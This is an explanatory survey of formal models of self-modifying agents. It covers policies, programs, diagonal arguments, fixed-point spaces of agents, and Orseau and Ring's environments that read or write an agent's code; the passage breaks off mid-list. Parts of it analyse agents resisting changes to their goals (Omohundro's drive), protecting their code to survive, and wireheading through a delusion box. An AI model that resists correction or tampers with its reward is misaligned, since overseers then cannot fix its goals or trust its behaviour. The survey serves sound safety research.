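# Formalising self-modifying agents: how policies, programs and codes are represented

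## Agents, policies, programs and what counts as self-modification

A self-modifying agent is a system that can change the rule or program by which it will act later. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the examples of a robot that plugs itself into a terminal and patches its own software, and a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer. It is one of a small group of mathematical papers that study what agents would do with this ability. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a practical case, in which the agent is a frozen language model wrapped in prompts, tools and code, and it rewrites this wrapping in response to its own failures.

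The formal work starts from a standard model in which self-modification is impossible, and then adds it. Authors add it in different ways, which accounts for much of their disagreement.

### The standard model

At each time step, the agent takes an action *a* from a finite set, and the environment then returns a percept *e*, which is what the agent observes. The history *h* is the sequence of actions and percepts up to a given time. For example, if the possible actions are "work" and "idle" and the possible percepts are "done" and "not done", the history after two steps might be (work, done, idle, not done).

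A policy, π, is a function that gives an action for every history, including those that never occur. The agent does not know how the environment will respond, so the model includes a belief, ρ, that gives the probability of each percept after a given history and action. In the work-and-idle world, ρ gives "done" a probability of 0.8 after work and 0 after idle.

A utility function, *u*, gives each history a score between 0 and 1. Here it returns 1 if the latest percept is "done" and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a numerical reward, is the special case where each percept contains a reward and the utility function returns that reward. Everitt and colleagues prefer the general version because a utility function can also depend on the agent's actions.

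The model sums the utility from every step, using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The next step's utility counts in full, the one after that is multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on. With γ = 0.9, a unit of utility ten steps later counts about 0.35 times as much, and the total can never exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

What the agent can expect from a policy is that policy's value. Two formulas define it together:

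V(h) = Q(h, π(h))

Q(h, a) = E[ u(hae) + γ V(hae) ]

Here *hae* is the history *h* extended by the action *a* and the percept *e*, and E averages over the possible percepts, weighted by ρ. The value of an action is the expected sum of the utility right after it and the discounted value of the resulting history. The value of a history is the value of the action that the policy picks there. The V on the right-hand side is correct only if π still chooses the actions at the next step. This holds if nothing can modify the agent, but if the agent can replace π, we have to decide what to use in place of that V.

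The most famous policy in this setting is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's formal ideal of an intelligent agent. Its belief is a mixture over all computable environments. Every program that reproduces the percepts so far gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length, so simpler explanations count for more, and AIXI takes the action with the highest expected reward under that mixture. One proposed measure of intelligence is the reward an agent can expect across all computable environments, weighted towards the simple ones, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that AIXI is the upper bound of this measure by definition. But no program computes AIXI. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter calls it more a formal definition than an algorithm, since it is only "limit-computable", meaning that a machine can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the answer, but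 can never tell that it has settled. A problem that matters more for self-modification is that AIXI cannot represent a world that contains its own source code. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that the environments AIXI considers are computable and AIXI is not, so it cannot be part of any of them.

### Policies and programs

A policy fixes what the agent does in every situation, while a program is a finite text that a machine runs to produce those actions. AIXI shows that the two are different, because it is a policy without a program. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call them the agent function and the agent program. The textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* illustrates the difference with a vacuum cleaner that moves between two squares. A table of its agent function needs a row for every possible sequence of percepts, so the table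 is infinite. A program for the same function fits on one line: if this square is dirty, suck; otherwise move to the other square.

Many programs can compute one policy. Take these two, for the agent that can work or idle:

```
Program 1:  output work

Program 2:  n := number of percepts so far
            if n*n + n is even, output work
            otherwise, output idle
```

n² + n equals n(n + 1), and one of two neighbouring whole numbers is always even, so n² + n is always even and Program 2 never idles. The two programs therefore have the same policy, although their texts have almost nothing in common. An agent that swaps one for the other rewrites its code without changing its behaviour. Replacing the word "even" with "odd" in Program 2 is a tiny edit, but it produces an agent that never works again.

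This example assumes that computation takes no time. Russell and Subramanian drop that assumption. In their model, the machine runs the program for one time step, and the output for that step may be a null action if the program hasn't reached a decision. On a slow enough machine, Program 2 would then compute a different function from Program 1, because it would spend some of its steps doing arithmetic. A rewrite that only speeds up the code can therefore change the agent's policy in their model, but not in the standard one. This is awkward for the standard model because faster code is one of the most natural reasons for an agent to rewrite itself.

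Every program, run on a given machine, implements exactly one agent function, but some agent functions have no program that implements them on that machine. Some of these functions are uncomputable, and others take the machine too long to compute. Russell and Subramanian's example is tournament chess on an ordinary personal computer. A well-defined function maximises expected points against a given set of grandmasters, but they hold that no program for that machine implements it. A program could find the best move by searching the game to the end, but it would lose on time before it finished.

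### Why learning does not count

It is tempting to think that any agent that learns is modifying itself. On the definitions above, it isn't.

Q-learning, which Watkins and Dayan (1992) analyse in *Q-Learning*, is the standard example. The algorithm keeps a table with one entry for each pair of a state and an action, estimating how good that action is in that state. After every step, it moves the relevant entry a fraction of the way (the step size) towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best entry for the next state. In the work-and-idle world, treated as a single state, with all entries starting at 0 and a step size of 0.1, one successful spell of work raises the entry for work to 0.1. If the agent picks the action with the highest entry, it now picks work, whereas before the actions were tied.

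The table has changed, and so has the map from states to actions, but the function from histories to actions has not. That function starts with a table of zeros, runs the whole history through the update rule, and takes the action with the highest entry. It already specified an action for the history in which work succeeds and for the history in which work fails. Q-learning usually adds some random exploration, in which case the function returns probabilities of actions but still doesn't change. Everitt and colleagues state that, for this reason, Q-learning and its relative SARSA make no policy modifications in their framework.

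Part of the confusion is about terminology. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) use "policy" for the map from states to actions and "learning rule" for the function that selects such a map based on the history. In these terms, a Q-learner changes its policy all the time while its learning rule stays fixed.

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) compares two Q-learners in an environment that switches at random among ten tasks, with probability 0.001 per step. One learner kept its step size at 0.1, while the other's shrank to zero, so that its table eventually stopped changing. Over 250 runs, the learner with the constant step size earned more reward on average. Both learners are fixed functions of the history, even though the first one's table may keep changing forever.

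They also prove that for any agent in any environment, there are infinitely many sets of other agents, none containing the agent itself, such that the agent acts as if it were switching among the members of the set. Any agent can therefore be described as changing its policy, which is a problem for anyone hoping to detect self-modification from behaviour. Conversely, if an agent replaces its policy at step five, an outside observer can write down a single function that describes all of its behaviour, before and after the replacement.

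Self-modification, then, differs from learning in that the model represents the choice of the next policy as something the agent does. This matters for planning because an agent has to predict which policy will choose its future actions, and it can weigh a replacement only if its model represents one. A Q-learner modifies itself in this sense when it opens its own source file and deletes the update rule, but not when it applies that rule.

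### What there is to rewrite

In the simplest models, the agent rewrites its policy. Everitt and colleagues define each action as a world action, such as work or idle, paired with a label for the policy that will choose the next action.

In another of their models, the agent rewrites its utility function and then follows the policy that is best according to the new one. Their example is a chess-playing agent that submits its moves as text and is rewarded for legal moves and for winning. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that resets its utility function to always return 1, after which it rates every position as perfect, even a lost one.

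An agent that can install any utility function can, in effect, install any policy. For any policy, we can define a utility function that equals 1 when the latest action is the one that policy would have chosen, and 0 otherwise. The policy is optimal for that utility function. Rewriting the utility function therefore differs from rewriting the policy only if the new utility function also affects how the agent judges the rewrite.

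Code and memory can also change together, and the agent need not make the changes itself. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau study environments that can read and write the agent's program, so the agent can die. This is a step towards embedded agents, whose code and memory are part of the world they act on.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) defines self-modification as any change an agent makes to the components that govern its learning and decision-making. It lists five: the space of hypotheses the agent can represent, its update algorithm, the layer that decides which edits to accept, its memory, and its reward or utility interface. Under this much broader definition, an agent that writes a note to itself has modified itself, because it has altered its memory. Everitt and colleagues would call that learning if a fixed rule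 determines the note from the history. The language-model agent with rewritable prompts can be described either way. If the prompt counts as memory, the frozen model and its procedure for revising prompts follow one policy throughout, whereas if the prompt counts as part of the program, every revision installs a successor. Both readings are acceptable, but a theorem about self-modification may apply under only one of them.

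### Omohundro's argument

The formal models were largely built to test an argument that Omohundro (2007) made in plain English in *The Basic AI Drives*: almost any sufficiently advanced AI system will protect its utility function from modification. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence in 2008.

*AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk, briefly explains how an agent would decide whether to modify itself. An agent takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. Changing its own software has unusually large effects because it alters everything the agent does afterwards. If the change makes the agent better at its task, the goal benefits for ever. But a change that shifts the goal, even subtly, would make all later versions work for something else. The agent will refuse such a change because it judges that future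 by its current goal and finds it terrible. Omohundro illustrates this with an agent that loves books and an arsonist who talks it into a new goal of burning them.

Omohundro allowed for exceptions in which agents would not keep their goals. A utility function might refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the time during which the function stored in the agent is zero. Storing the function might take so many resources that the agent does better by deleting the parts it is unlikely to need. Or an agent might add a desire for revenge and show it to its opponents to deter them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds cases of duress, such as an agent so poor that it accepts payment to promote a marketer's products. In each case the change is an improvement according to the agent's present utility function, so the exceptions limit Omohundro's conclusion but don't contradict his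 reasoning.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, called Omohundro's paper "closely reasoned but non-mathematical", which is fair. The argument applies only to an agent that already maximises expected utility, foresees how its altered self would behave, and scores that behaviour by its current utility function. Omohundro treats the last two as part of being a competent agent, but a designer could write a value function that leaves out either one. Everitt and colleagues set out to state the argument precisely and find where it fails.

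### Three programs

The work-and-idle world is enough to see what is at stake. Keep the beliefs, the utility function and the discount factor of 0.9 from above, and let each action also install the program that will act at the next step. Three programs are available:

| Program | World action | Program it installs |
|---|---|---|
| W | work | W |
| I | idle | I |
| S | work | I |

W works and I idles, and both keep themselves in place. S works once and then replaces itself with I, which idles forever.

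S works only once because I replaces it after the first step. For every history, S returns "work, and install I", so its world action always matches W's. Comparing the two programs by their world actions alone would therefore show no difference, even though starting with W gives an agent that works forever and starting with S gives one that stops after a single step. A program could instead work at the first step, idle at every later one, and always install itself. Its behaviour in the world would be indistinguishable from that of S followed by I, but it would never have modified itself.

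## Choosing what stands for the agent: a function, a name or a program

In the table of W, I and S, each program installs its successor by giving the successor's letter. Everitt and colleagues show that an action cannot instead contain the next policy itself if the agent may choose any policy.

### Why an action cannot contain every policy

Suppose that an action is a pair, (world action, next policy), and that Π is the set of all policies. A history records actions, so it now also records the policies that the agent installed. A policy has to give an action for every history. Π is therefore a set of functions whose inputs contain the members of Π, and this makes Π too large to exist. In the work-and-idle world, Cantor's diagonal argument runs as follows:

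1. For each policy π, let h(π) be the one-step history in which the agent worked, installed π and observed "done". Different policies give different histories.
2. Define a policy D. After h(π), D takes the opposite world action to the one π takes there, and installs whatever π installs there. After any other history, D works and installs some fixed policy.
3. D gives an action for every history, so it is a policy and belongs to Π.
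4. The history h(D) therefore exists. By step 2, D works after h(D) if and only if D idles after h(D), which is a contradiction.

A small case shows the mechanism. Suppose there were only three policies, A, B and C, with these world actions:

| Policy | After installing A | After installing B | After installing C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | work | idle | work |
| B | work | work | idle |
| C | idle | idle | idle |
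| D | idle | idle | work |

D differs from A in the first column, from B in the second and from C in the third. Higuchi (2025), in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, works through a similar table and notes that a larger one would still leave out a policy. If we add D as a fourth policy, we also have to add a fourth column, and a new policy built the same way will differ from D in that column.

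Everitt and colleagues make the argument by counting. There are at least as many histories as policies, and at least two possible actions after each history, so there are at least 2^|Π| policies. This is a contradiction, because 2^|Π| is always larger than |Π|. (Their printed formula mistakenly counts percepts among a policy's outputs, but the inequality holds without them.) The contradiction requires at least two possible actions, so it doesn't arise for an agent with only one world action and one policy, which has no choices to make.

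### Names for policies

In Everitt and colleagues' policy self-modification model, each action includes a name for the agent's next policy. The model has four parts: a finite set of world actions, a finite set of percepts, a non-empty set P of names, and an interpretation map ι that takes each name to a policy. If the agent outputs (work, p), the policy ι(p) chooses the next action. Because histories record names instead of policies, we can define the set of histories first and then the set of policies Π, without circularity.

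The table of W, I and S is a model of this kind. Its names are the three letters, and ι(W) is the function that returns (work, W) after every history. W can install itself without containing itself because its output refers to it only by its letter.

Most policies in that model have no name. The histories are finite sequences built from six actions and two percepts, so they are countable, but the functions from histories to actions are uncountable. For example, let D be a policy that, after any history in which the agent has just installed the name p, takes the opposite world action to the one ι(p) takes there. D differs from ι(p) for every p, so it has no name. An agent can start with D, since the initial policy needs no name, but no agent can switch to it.

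Missing names matter when good policies are left without one. Suppose that only I and S have names. The agent then does best by working and installing S. S works once more and installs I, which idles from then on. The expected total is 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.52, compared with 8 for an agent that could install W.

In an appendix, Everitt and colleagues prove that a modeller can always close this gap by adding one name. They begin with an agent that can't modify itself and chooses only world actions. It has finitely many actions and percepts, and discounting makes the distant future count for almost nothing. These conditions guarantee that the agent has an optimal policy, w.

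They then compare w with agents that modify themselves. Any chain of policies such an agent installs amounts to a rule for choosing world actions in response to percepts. An agent without self-modification could have followed the same rule, so no chain of policies can earn more than w. This step requires the belief and the utility function to be modification-independent. If the environment reacted to the names in the record, two agents with the same world actions could earn different amounts.

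The last step is to invent a name, p\*, and define the policy it stands for, ι(p\*). This policy deletes the names from the history, takes the world action that w would take, and outputs p\* again. It earns exactly what w earns, so p\* names an optimal policy. Adding p\* creates new actions and new histories, so the old policies also need actions for those histories. Any choice will do, because none of these policies can earn more than w.

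This theorem is about what a modeller may add to a model, and it does not guarantee that a particular set of names already contains a good policy. If the names are programs and no program computes w, then p\* labels something that no machine can run.

In Everitt and colleagues' model of utility modification, the utility functions serve as names, and ι maps each one to a policy that is optimal for it. The agent may choose any utility function without a size problem, because utility functions in this model score only world actions and percepts and never take other utility functions as input. Most policies still lack names. Every policy that ignores the record of past modifications is optimal for some utility function, but a policy may also depend on which utility functions the agent had before, and there are more such policies than utility functions.

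### Policies that return policies

In Hibbard's model, a self-modifying policy π returns the next policy itself rather than a name for it. Given a history h, it returns a pair, π(h) = (a, π′), where a is the action and π′ is the policy that acts next. Every policy in the set Π is thus a function from H, the set of histories, to A × Π, the set of action-policy pairs. This definition is circular, and Hibbard leaves open how to construct Π. He mentions a set of programs as one option and requires only that Π contain the optimal policy.

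It looks as though Cantor's argument should apply again. It doesn't, because Hibbard's histories record only actions and percepts. We can write down a Π that leaves out nothing. Let it be the set of all functions F that take a non-empty finite sequence of histories and return an action. To use F as a self-modifying policy, read it like this:

- The action after the history h is F(h).
- The next policy is the function that takes a sequence s and returns F(h, s), where (h, s) is the sequence s with h placed in front.

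The next policy is F with its first input filled in. This is an example of currying, which treats a function of two inputs as a function that takes the first input and returns a function of the second. Higuchi explains that this correspondence is exact for sets.

We must also check that every function from H to A × Π corresponds to a member of this Π. Given any function that returns the action a(h) and the policy G(h) after the history h, we define F by F(h) = a(h) for sequences of length one and F(h, s) = G(h)(s) for longer ones. Then F belongs to Π, its action after h is a(h), and its next policy is G(h). No other member of Π has both properties, so the functions from H to A × Π match the members of Π one to one.

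We need a matching here, rather than literal equality, because no function can return itself. Standard set theory treats a function as a set of input-output pairs and forbids a set from containing itself, even indirectly. The functions F avoid this problem because they return only actions.

This Π contains the three programs from before. W returns "work" for every sequence and I returns "idle" for every sequence, while S returns "work" for sequences of length one and "idle" for longer ones. If we fill in the first input of S, the remaining function always returns "idle", so S installs the policy I. A policy that never modifies itself is one that looks only at the last history in the sequence. This Π also contains an optimal policy, which applies w to the last history, whereas Hibbard had to assume that an optimal policy existed.

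An agent can count as changing in the model with names but not in Hibbard's. Suppose the name W1 returns (work, W2) and the name W2 returns (work, W1). The agent always works, but its name alternates. Under Everitt and colleagues' definitions, W1 and W2 are different policies because they return different names, so the agent modifies itself at every step. In the Π we just built, both correspond to the function that always returns "work", so the agent has a single policy that never changes.

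If Hibbard's histories also recorded the installed policies, H would contain members of Π. Defining Π as "all functions from sequences of histories to actions" would then be circular, because we would need Π to know what the histories are. Cantor's argument shows that no non-empty set Π can satisfy this circular definition. The contradiction comes from requiring a policy to accept all policies as inputs, not from allowing it to return them.

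Hibbard's model loses little by leaving the policies out of the history, since a successor is a different function and can behave differently without consulting any record. But the model can't represent an environment that inspects the agent's code, because the agent is only a function on an infinite set of histories, which the environment couldn't read.

### Programs as names

Everitt and colleagues suggest using all finite strings of 0s and 1s as the set of names, and a program interpreter as ι. A machine can store such a name, run it and examine its text before installing it. It can do none of these things with a bare function or an arbitrary label like p\*.

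A drawback of using programs is that they cover only countably many policies. Each length has finitely many strings, so we can list all strings in order of length and give every program a numbered place. This leaves out some policies that a designer would care about, such as AIXI, which an agent can never install if its successors must be programs.

Treating ι as a program interpreter also raises a problem. ι must map every string to a policy, and a policy must return an action after every history, but some programs run forever without producing an output. If the modeller stipulates that such a program idles, ι is well defined but not computable, because computing it would require detecting which programs never finish. Imposing a time limit, after which the agent idles, makes ι computable, but then no string maps to some computable policies.

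No choice of convention can avoid this loss. Higuchi proves that no computable table with an entry in every place has every computable yes-or-no function among its rows. The proof repeats the construction of D. If the table is computable, so is the function that reverses each entry on its diagonal, and that function is missing from the table. An interpreter that always returns an answer therefore leaves out some computable policies.

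Programs also bring back the fact that many texts compute the same policy, and no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs do. To see why, take any machine M and write this program for the work-and-idle agent:

```
n := number of percepts so far
run M for n steps
if M has stopped, output idle
otherwise, output work
```

The program always produces an answer after a finite amount of computation. If the machine M never stops, the agent works forever, and the program computes the same policy as the one-line program "output work". If M stops, the two policies differ. An algorithm that could decide whether any two programs compute the same policy could therefore also decide whether any given machine stops, and Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for every machine.

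This rules out a general method, but many particular comparisons are easy, such as the one with n² + n. An agent that rewrites its code only when it can establish that its behaviour will stay the same will accept some rewrites but must reject others that are harmless. This limitation doesn't appear in the model with names, because ι supplies the policy that each name stands for, so nothing has to work it out.

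### A space of agents that leaves nothing out

Cantor's argument is about all functions, but if a model admits only some functions, a set may be able to represent every admissible function on itself. Dana Scott used this idea around 1970 to build models of the lambda calculus, a formal language in which every expression can act as a function on every other. The nLab entry *reflexive object* describes the general pattern, an object U with maps in both directions between U and the functions from U to itself.

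In *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*, first posted in March 2017, Garrabrant (2018) asks for something similar for agents. Consider an agent that observes one other agent and then takes action A or action B, possibly at random. Its policy gives the probability of taking A, a number in [0,1], for every agent that it might observe. Let X be the space of all agents, and let f take each agent to its policy. Garrabrant wants f to be continuous, so that a small change in an agent makes only a small change in its policy, and wants every continuous function from X to [0,1] to be the policy of some agent. Garrabrant asks whether any space X meets both conditions. In such a space, f would play the role of ι, and every continuous policy would have a name.

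The usual diagonal argument does not rule this out. Garrabrant explains why, using a theorem of William Lawvere that underlies all such arguments. Suppose that the policies of the agents in X include every admissible function from X to a set of outputs B, and let g be any admissible function from B to itself. Then some agent d has the policy "on observing x, apply g to whatever x outputs on observing x". When d observes itself, its output b must satisfy b = g(b), so g has a fixed point.

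If the outputs are "work" and "idle", g can swap them. The swap has no fixed point, so the theorem gives a contradiction, as in Cantor's argument. But if the output is the probability p of taking action A, every continuous g has a fixed point, because every continuous function from [0,1] to itself does. The swap then becomes the function that takes p to 1 − p, whose fixed point is 1/2. An agent that does the opposite of what each agent does with itself would, on observing itself, take action A with probability 1/2, without contradiction.

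The same reasoning gives a test for proposed constructions. A rotation of a circle is continuous and has no fixed point, so no space of agents can cover all continuous functions from itself to a circle. Any construction that would work equally well for the circle must therefore contain a mistake. Garrabrant also reports an argument by Sam Eisenstat that f cannot have a continuous inverse. Such an inverse would give a continuous rule for picking a fixed point of every continuous function from [0,1] to itself, and no such rule exists.

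Part of the motivation was mathematical, since a space like X would let us derive the fixed-point property of [0,1] from Lawvere's theorem, which covers self-reference in logic and computing. That property is the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's theorem, which mathematicians use to prove that games have equilibria.

Another part came from game theory. In *The Ubiquitous Converse Lawvere Problem*, Garrabrant (2017) asks for a stronger property, that for every continuous way of assigning policies to agents, at least one agent already has the policy assigned to it. This would guarantee a "FairBot" for the prisoner's dilemma, which cooperates with each opponent with the same probability that the opponent cooperates with it, and an "UnfairBot", which cooperates with one minus that probability. When the two play each other, both cooperate with probability 1/2.

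In the comments on Garrabrant's post, Alex Mennen wrote up David Simmons's proof that no metric space X works if we require uniform continuity. Uniform continuity means that the precision of input needed for a given precision of output is the same everywhere. For any candidate f, Simmons constructs a policy that needs more precise input than f allows. Mennen thinks this case is relevant to real agents because an agent that must compute its action within a fixed budget, whatever it observes, has a uniformly continuous policy. Simmons also ruled out ordinary continuity for locally compact Polish spaces, which include all Euclidean spaces.

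McCallum (2020), in *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, shows that no topological space A maps continuously onto the set of continuous functions from A to [0,1] when that set has an exponential topology. This topology makes currying work, so that a continuous function of two inputs corresponds to a continuous map into the space of functions. For some spaces A, the set has no exponential topology. We can still ask whether those spaces have a continuous function of two agents whose rows include every continuous policy, but McCallum's theorem doesn't cover that question.

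The proof also has a problem. McCallum argues that Lawvere's theorem is constructive and Brouwer's is not, and looks for a contradiction in a model of RCA₀, a weak system of arithmetic, where some continuous function from [0,1] to itself supposedly has no fixed point. But RCA₀ proves the intermediate value theorem, which implies that every such function has a fixed point. The standard examples without a fixed point in such models start in two dimensions, with the square. McCallum's theorem may well be true, but the printed proof seems to need a repair, and until it has one, Simmons's results are safer to rely on.

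McCallum also has a positive result for a weaker question, which uses two notions of closeness on the same set of agents. Each agent is a string of bits whose length is the first uncountable ordinal. For observation, two agents are close if they agree on some finite set of bits. For the continuity of f, they are close only if they agree on an initial stretch, which may be infinitely long but must be countable. McCallum then lets a countable initial stretch of each agent encode its entire policy. All agents that share this stretch have the same policy, so f is constant near every agent and therefore continuous. This technically meets the requirement, but Garrabrant wanted continuity so that similar agents would behave similarly, and here "similar" means "sharing the whole description of the policy". McCallum concedes that the set of agents may be too big for practical use.

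*Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (Sam Eisenstat, 2017) weakens the question in another way, by replacing continuous functions with randomised programs that can consult a reflective oracle. The oracle answers questions about such programs, sometimes at random. Eisenstat proves that one of these programs can run every policy of the same kind and always produce an answer, which no ordinary program can do for all ordinary computable policies.

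*The Countable Reals* (Bauer and Hanson, 2024) changes the logic instead. It constructs a topos, a mathematical universe with its own internal logic, that lacks the law of excluded middle and the axiom of countable choice. The construction relies on a sequence of numbers in [0,1] discovered by Joseph Miller. If a program computes a number in [0,1] from this sequence, and the result is the same however the sequence is written down, then that number is already in the sequence.

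In Bauer and Hanson's universe, a single numbered list contains every function from the natural numbers to [0,1]. If we number the agents, every policy that returns a probability has an agent, and Brouwer's theorem follows from Lawvere's in a few lines. But Cantor's proof that no list contains every function from the natural numbers to {0, 1} still holds, because it uses neither of the principles this universe lacks. So if agents must choose between work and idle without randomising, some policies have no agent.

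## Choosing who writes the next program: the agent or its environment

In Everitt and colleagues' model with names, the policy that an agent installs is always the one that acts next. A real robot has no such guarantee. Its program sits on a disk, and a technician, a virus or a failing chip can alter it between one step and the next. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring built a series of models in 2011 and 2012 that differ in what the environment can do with the agent's code:

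| Model | Environment reads the code | Environment changes the code | Environment runs the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only model (2011) | yes | no | no |
| Fully modifiable agent (2011) | yes | yes | no |
| Resource-bounded agent (2012) | no | no | no |
| Space-embedded agent (2012) | yes | yes | no |
| Space-time-embedded agent (2012) | yes | yes | yes |

### An environment that reads the code

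Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, let the environment read the agent's code but not change it. An action x is a pair (a, c′), where a is a world action and c′ is the text of the program that acts next. An outside computer of unlimited speed runs the text. With a discount factor γ in place of Orseau and Ring's more general weights, the value of taking action x after the history h is

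V(h, x) = Σₑ ρ(e | hx) [ u(hxe) + γ V(hxe, c′(hxe)) ]

The sum runs over the possible percepts e. Here c′ is a text, and c′(hxe) is the action it outputs when the computer runs it on the extended history. In the last term, therefore, whichever program is installed chooses the next action. The belief ρ depends on the whole of x, including the text, because an environment that reads the code can respond to it. This dependence violates the modification-independence assumption that Everitt and colleagues use to prove that self-modification never outperforms a fixed policy.

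Orseau and Ring use a thought experiment called the Simpleton Gambit to ask whether agents would modify themselves to their own detriment. The environment offers a very high reward to an agent that turns itself into a program that can only repeat a default action. Suppose an agent in the work-and-idle world that installs I will observe "done" at every later step, even though it idles. If it works once while installing I, it can expect 0.8 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.8, compared with 8 for working forever, so it should accept the offer.

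If the offer is false, the agent gets 0.8 from its last period of work and nothing afterwards, because program I never revises the decision. An agent that believes the offer is genuine with probability p expects 0.8 + 9p from accepting, so it should accept only if p is above 0.8. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* likewise says, in general terms, that a utility maximiser accepts a genuine offer and that an agent that is wrong about the offer ends up with very little.

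*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments, cites this work as part of the evidence that an agent can avoid harming itself if it changes its code directly and can predict the consequences. "Harm" here must mean a loss of expected utility, because an agent that accepts a genuine gambit destroys nearly all of its abilities but still does well by its own standard.

### Reacting to the text or to the behaviour

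An environment that has the agent's code can respond to the text itself, for example by rewarding only agents whose file starts with certain characters. It can also run the code to find out what the agent would do in some situation, and respond to that.

Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, study extended environments, which can depend on the agent's policy but don't rewrite it. An extended environment is a function μ that takes the agent's policy π and the history and returns the next percept. Cantor's argument doesn't rule out this definition, because policies take only percepts and actions as inputs, not other policies or environments.

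Two agents can behave identically and still receive different rewards in such an environment. Alexander and colleagues prove this with an example, adapted here to the actions work and idle. At the start, the environment simulates the agent on a history in which it has just idled. It gives a reward of 1 if the agent would work next and 0 otherwise, and all later rewards are 0. One agent always works, and another works except after that particular history, where it idles. Neither idles at the first step, so the history never occurs and both agents work forever, but the first receives 1 and the second receives 0.

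Alexander and colleagues call an extended environment computable if some program can produce its percepts when given any program for the agent, and produces the same percepts for all programs that compute the same policy. The two programs for working forever, "output work" and the one that checks whether n² + n is even, must therefore receive the same percepts, whereas an environment that reads the program's text could reward one and not the other.

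Their "Tempting Button" environment shows how badly ordinary learners can do when rewards depend on hypothetical behaviour. A quarter of the rooms the agent enters contain a button. The reward is 1 for pushing it and −1 for not pushing it. In the other rooms, the agent's action has no effect. The environment simulates what the agent would do if the room had a button, and gives a reward of −1 if it would push and 1 if it wouldn't. An agent that always pushes averages −0.5 per step, while one that never pushes averages 0.5.

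Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms for 100,000 steps, with five random seeds each. Q-learning averaged about −0.45, and PPO, the best of the four, about −0.24. Pushing a button always brings an immediate reward and has no bad consequences later, so an agent that learns only from what it did and what followed cannot connect its losses in the other rooms with its habit of pushing. To make that connection, it would have to consider what it would do if there were a button.

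In practice, an environment can easily respond to an agent's code as well as its behaviour. An earlier version of the paper by Alexander and colleagues describes an environment that uses a debugger to count the steps the agent's code takes to choose an action, and rewards fast agents. Two programs for the same policy can differ in speed, so they can receive different rewards.

### The delusion box

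In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau begin with an agent whose code cannot be changed but which has a delusion box, meaning any mechanism that lets an agent alter its own percepts. The inner part of the environment produces a percept, the box applies a function d to it, and the agent observes only the result. The agent picks d at each step as part of its action.

A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of the percept, so it can set the box to report full reward. Ring and Orseau calculate how confident the agent must be that the box exists before it will use it. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and let r be the average reward it expects per step without using the box. Using the box earns at least P, because the box delivers a reward of 1 if it exists. Not using it earns at most Pr + (1 − P), which assumes full reward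 in every world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box if P exceeds 1/(2 − r), and may use it at lower values of P. With r = 0.8, the threshold is about 0.83.

They consider three other agents:

- A goal-seeking agent gets utility once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and prefers this to happen early. It uses the box to produce the shortest series of observations that counts as success.
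- A prediction-seeking agent gets utility for predicting its next percept correctly, and it uses the box to make its percepts trivially predictable.
- A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many candidate environments as possible. Percepts that it wrote itself rule out very little, so it has reason to leave the box alone.

Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" backed by "arguments", which they say are less rigorous than theorems and proofs. The calculation for the reward-seeking agent is close to a proof. The case for the knowledge-seeking agent is weaker because it covers only an ideal version that already knows the true environment. They merely expect the learning version to behave similarly.

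An agent that manipulates its reward signal in this way is said to wirehead. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) starts from AIXI, which is fully separate from its environment, and defines a spectrum of partially embedded agents with different opportunities to wirehead. The delusion box lies near the AIXI end, because the agent can tamper with its inputs but its code is safe.

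### An environment that writes the code

Ring and Orseau then let the environment write the code as well as read it. The agent's action x now has three parts: a setting for the delusion box, a world action, and a proposed next program c′. The environment returns a percept o together with a program c, which is the one that acts next. The value of an action becomes

V(h, x) = Σ₍ₒ,c₎ ρ(o, c | hx) [ u(h′) + γ V(h′, c(h′)) ]

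where h′ is the history extended by x, o and c. Both c and c′ are texts. The important change from the read-only model is in the last term, where c replaces c′. The proposal matters only through its influence on what the environment returns.

Suppose that a fault in the work-and-idle world turns W into I with probability 0.1 after each step, and that nothing turns I back. The value v of running W then satisfies v = 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.9v, which gives about 4.2 instead of 8. Suppose also that the agent can idle for one step to shield its memory permanently, starting at once. Shielding is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, well above 4.2, so the agent should do it. An agent that used the standard value equation, which assumes that its present policy chooses all later actions, would compare 7.2 with 8 and refuse the shield.

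An agent that can lose its program is in effect mortal, and Ring and Orseau define a survival agent whose only goal is to keep its original code. Its utility is 1 at each step if its code is identical to the original, and 0 otherwise. Because the utility depends on the text of the code, it would drop to 0 if a technician replaced the program with a faster one that computed the same policy.

Survival can conflict with learning. Ring and Orseau describe an environment in which action 1 is harmless but action 0 deletes the agent's program for one step. Once a survival agent considers this environment likely enough, it never tries action 0 again, so it won't find out if action 0 later becomes harmless or useful.

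Their best-known claim is that a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box can come to behave exactly like a survival agent. They argue for it in a special case:

1. The agent's code can only be the original program or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action, sets the box to report 0, and proposes itself as the next program.
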